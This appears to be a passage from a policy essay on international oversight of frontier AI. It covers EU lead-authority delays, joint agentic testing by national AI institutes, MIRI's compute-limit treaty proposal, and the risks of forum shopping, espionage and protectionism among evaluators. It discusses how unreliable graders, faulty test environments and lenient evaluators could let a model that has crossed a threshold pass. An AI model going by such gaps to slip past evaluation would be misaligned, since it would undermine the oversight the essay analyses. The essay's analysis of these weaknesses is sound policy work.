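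On the day the law took effect in May 2018, campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish regulator thought Meta's contract with its users could justify the practice. The board overruled it, and Ireland fined Meta €390 million, but not until the end of 2022. In a separate case about WhatsApp, the Irish regulator had proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and the board's intervention raised it to €225 million.

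The board corrected a lenient lead authority, which counts in favour of the arrangement, but the advertising case took more than four years. Under rules adopted in 2025, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft. At the recent rate, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 18-fold in that time.

A regulator without a lead authority above it acted much faster. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had no European base then, so no other country's regulator was in charge. The company switched ChatGPT off in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making changes.

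The AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to supervise developers of general-purpose models, so there are no lead authorities for these models. Developers therefore cannot choose a lenient regulator within the EU, but they can still decide where in the world to train.

### Joint tests and mutual recognition

Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to a network set up in November 2024. It has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. Larger groups ran the second exercise in February 2025 and the third, without the United States, in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise.

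That exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes one strand of about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two AI models graded the results, and people checked the grades. The models' grades differed from the human grades about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages. Two institutes could therefore test the same model on the same tasks and reach different findings if one used human graders and the other used AI.

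In the cybersecurity strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models through two public sets of hacking tasks. They started with the same settings, including ten attempts per task, and then varied them. Making the models' answers more random lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Software faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. If a model solved 40 tasks out of 100 and faults affected 40% of its 60 failures, its score without the faults could have been from 40 to 64, so evaluators couldn't tell whether it had crossed a threshold of 50.

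The published summary gives no side-by-side scores for the three institutes, so it does not show how far they would have disagreed on a ruling. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), states that the participants were more concerned with understanding methodological problems than with the results.

A country can also take part in a joint test without being able to check it. Adan and colleagues classified what each member did and found that the institutes leading an exercise always ran the models too. They found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore's institute ran and scored them.

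No member of the network has publicly agreed to accept another's finding as its own, and in some ways the members are further from doing so than when they started. In late 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science of evaluation. In February 2026 NIST wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Advocating for national interests is normal in diplomacy, but it is awkward for a body whose findings other countries would have to trust.

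Under a more modest form of recognition, countries would accept each other's evidence but make their own rulings. The United States and the EU already accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the EU's AI Office could use a British test of a model's hacking ability, provided it received the settings, transcripts and known faults along with the score. The joint exercises have done useful groundwork for this.

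### Proposals for an international evaluator

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. These two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, and other powerful states could join the council later.

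The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. The coalition's technical authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but not smaller ones. Inspectors would track AI chips, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The proposal estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the upper limit.

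This body would rarely make threshold determinations like those METR or CAISI might make. Its inspectors would mostly measure chips and computation, though they would need judgement to approve mid-sized training runs and decide which research to ban. Scher and colleagues do not think anyone, including "regulators or an international standards body", could clear a superintelligent model as safe at present. They also do not ask the United States and China to rely on the shared inspectors, and the agreement would support each country's own efforts to check compliance.

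Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. Canada has proposed a smaller step, a Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three European think tanks have urged EU leaders to support it. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot give orders to banks. A similar board for AI could compare the institutes' findings and publish the differences, but developers could ignore it. The EU is also pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

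Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with American rules and extending them to other countries as early as possible. That way, an evaluator could begin work under one government's law without waiting for a treaty.

An international finding can stall even after inspectors have reported the facts. In June 2003, staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The agency's board, made up of member governments, did not formally find Iran in breach of its obligations until September 2005, and it sent the matter to the UN Security Council five months later. Some of the delay was deliberate, because governments were negotiating with Iran in the meantime. To avoid this, an AI body would have to let its technical staff make the finding and let governments decide only how to respond.

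An international evaluator could use experts who serve in a personal capacity instead of staff from rival national delegations. A version of this already works within a single legal system, the EU's. The European Commission has a scientific panel of 60 such experts, with at most three from any country. They include Americans, Canadians and one expert from China. The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and an alert can trigger an evaluation.

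Chinese developers would be the hardest to include. China does not belong to the network of institutes. EU law covers any Chinese company that sells in Europe, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first information requests went to leading developers around the world, Constantin reports. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a government cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Foreign institutes can test these models without permission once they are released, but no Western evaluator can reach unreleased Chinese models or training inside China.

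China and the United States would also each be unlikely to accept a halt ordered by the other's institute. A pause on training in both countries would realistically need either matching national rulings, which each side checks through its own intelligence agencies, or a body that both countries help run.

### Forum shopping, espionage and protectionism

If countries agreed to accept one another's clearances, a developer could take its model to the most lenient evaluator. The risk grows with the number of evaluators, even if all of them are honest. Suppose there are three, and each misses 20% of models that have crossed the threshold and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that have not. If their mistakes are independent, the rule for combining their rulings makes a large difference:

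| Rule for continuing | Crossed models that get through | Safe models that the rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| Any one clearance is enough | 49% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three must clear the model | 10% | 3% |
| All three must clear the model | 0.8% | 27% |

The first rule is the worst for public safety. The choice between the other two depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one model in five has crossed the threshold, requiring all three clearances does less harm than requiring two when a miss is at least about ten times as bad.

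In practice the evaluators' mistakes would overlap because they use similar tests, so the real differences would be smaller. The network's work on common methods makes findings easier to compare, but it also gives every institute the same blind spots, so each should keep some tests of its own.

The risk of espionage is a serious objection because an evaluator with access to the weights could copy the model. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. The EU can make a developer switch off its logs, which protects honest evaluators but would also make spying harder to detect.

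The American government could block foreign evaluators on these grounds. As written, the licence requirement it imposed on Anthropic's models in June would have covered British and European testers. Having a joint team work on the developer's premises would reduce the risk, because the weights would stay there and only the results would leave. Each country could also see that the others had run the agreed tests. The developer's home state might still refuse, and a foreign government would then have to decide without the evidence whether to close its market.

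A country can also use a safety ruling to protect its own companies. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against the EU's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, because the EU had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban and accepted American trade penalties. Requiring a similar assessment for AI rulings would be reasonable, but trade judges take years, and a developer shut out of Europe needs an answer in weeks. The EU's July regulation gives developers some earlier protection. Before the Commission fines a company, it must disclose the documents behind its preliminary findings, with secrets removed, and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

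The risk of protectionism is a reason to limit the effect of a foreign ruling, but a poor reason to ignore it. In the hypothetical case, the British finding could require the United States to pause the next training run for two weeks while a joint team repeated the disputed tests. The pause would then end automatically unless the American evaluator put the chance that the threshold had been crossed above 10%. Europe could close its own market in either case. A country that wanted to harm a rival's companies could delay them by two weeks at most, and its own companies would be subject to the same rule. The United States would still have the final say over training on its territory, so a biased CAISI could let the run resume, but other countries' evaluators would already have seen the same results.
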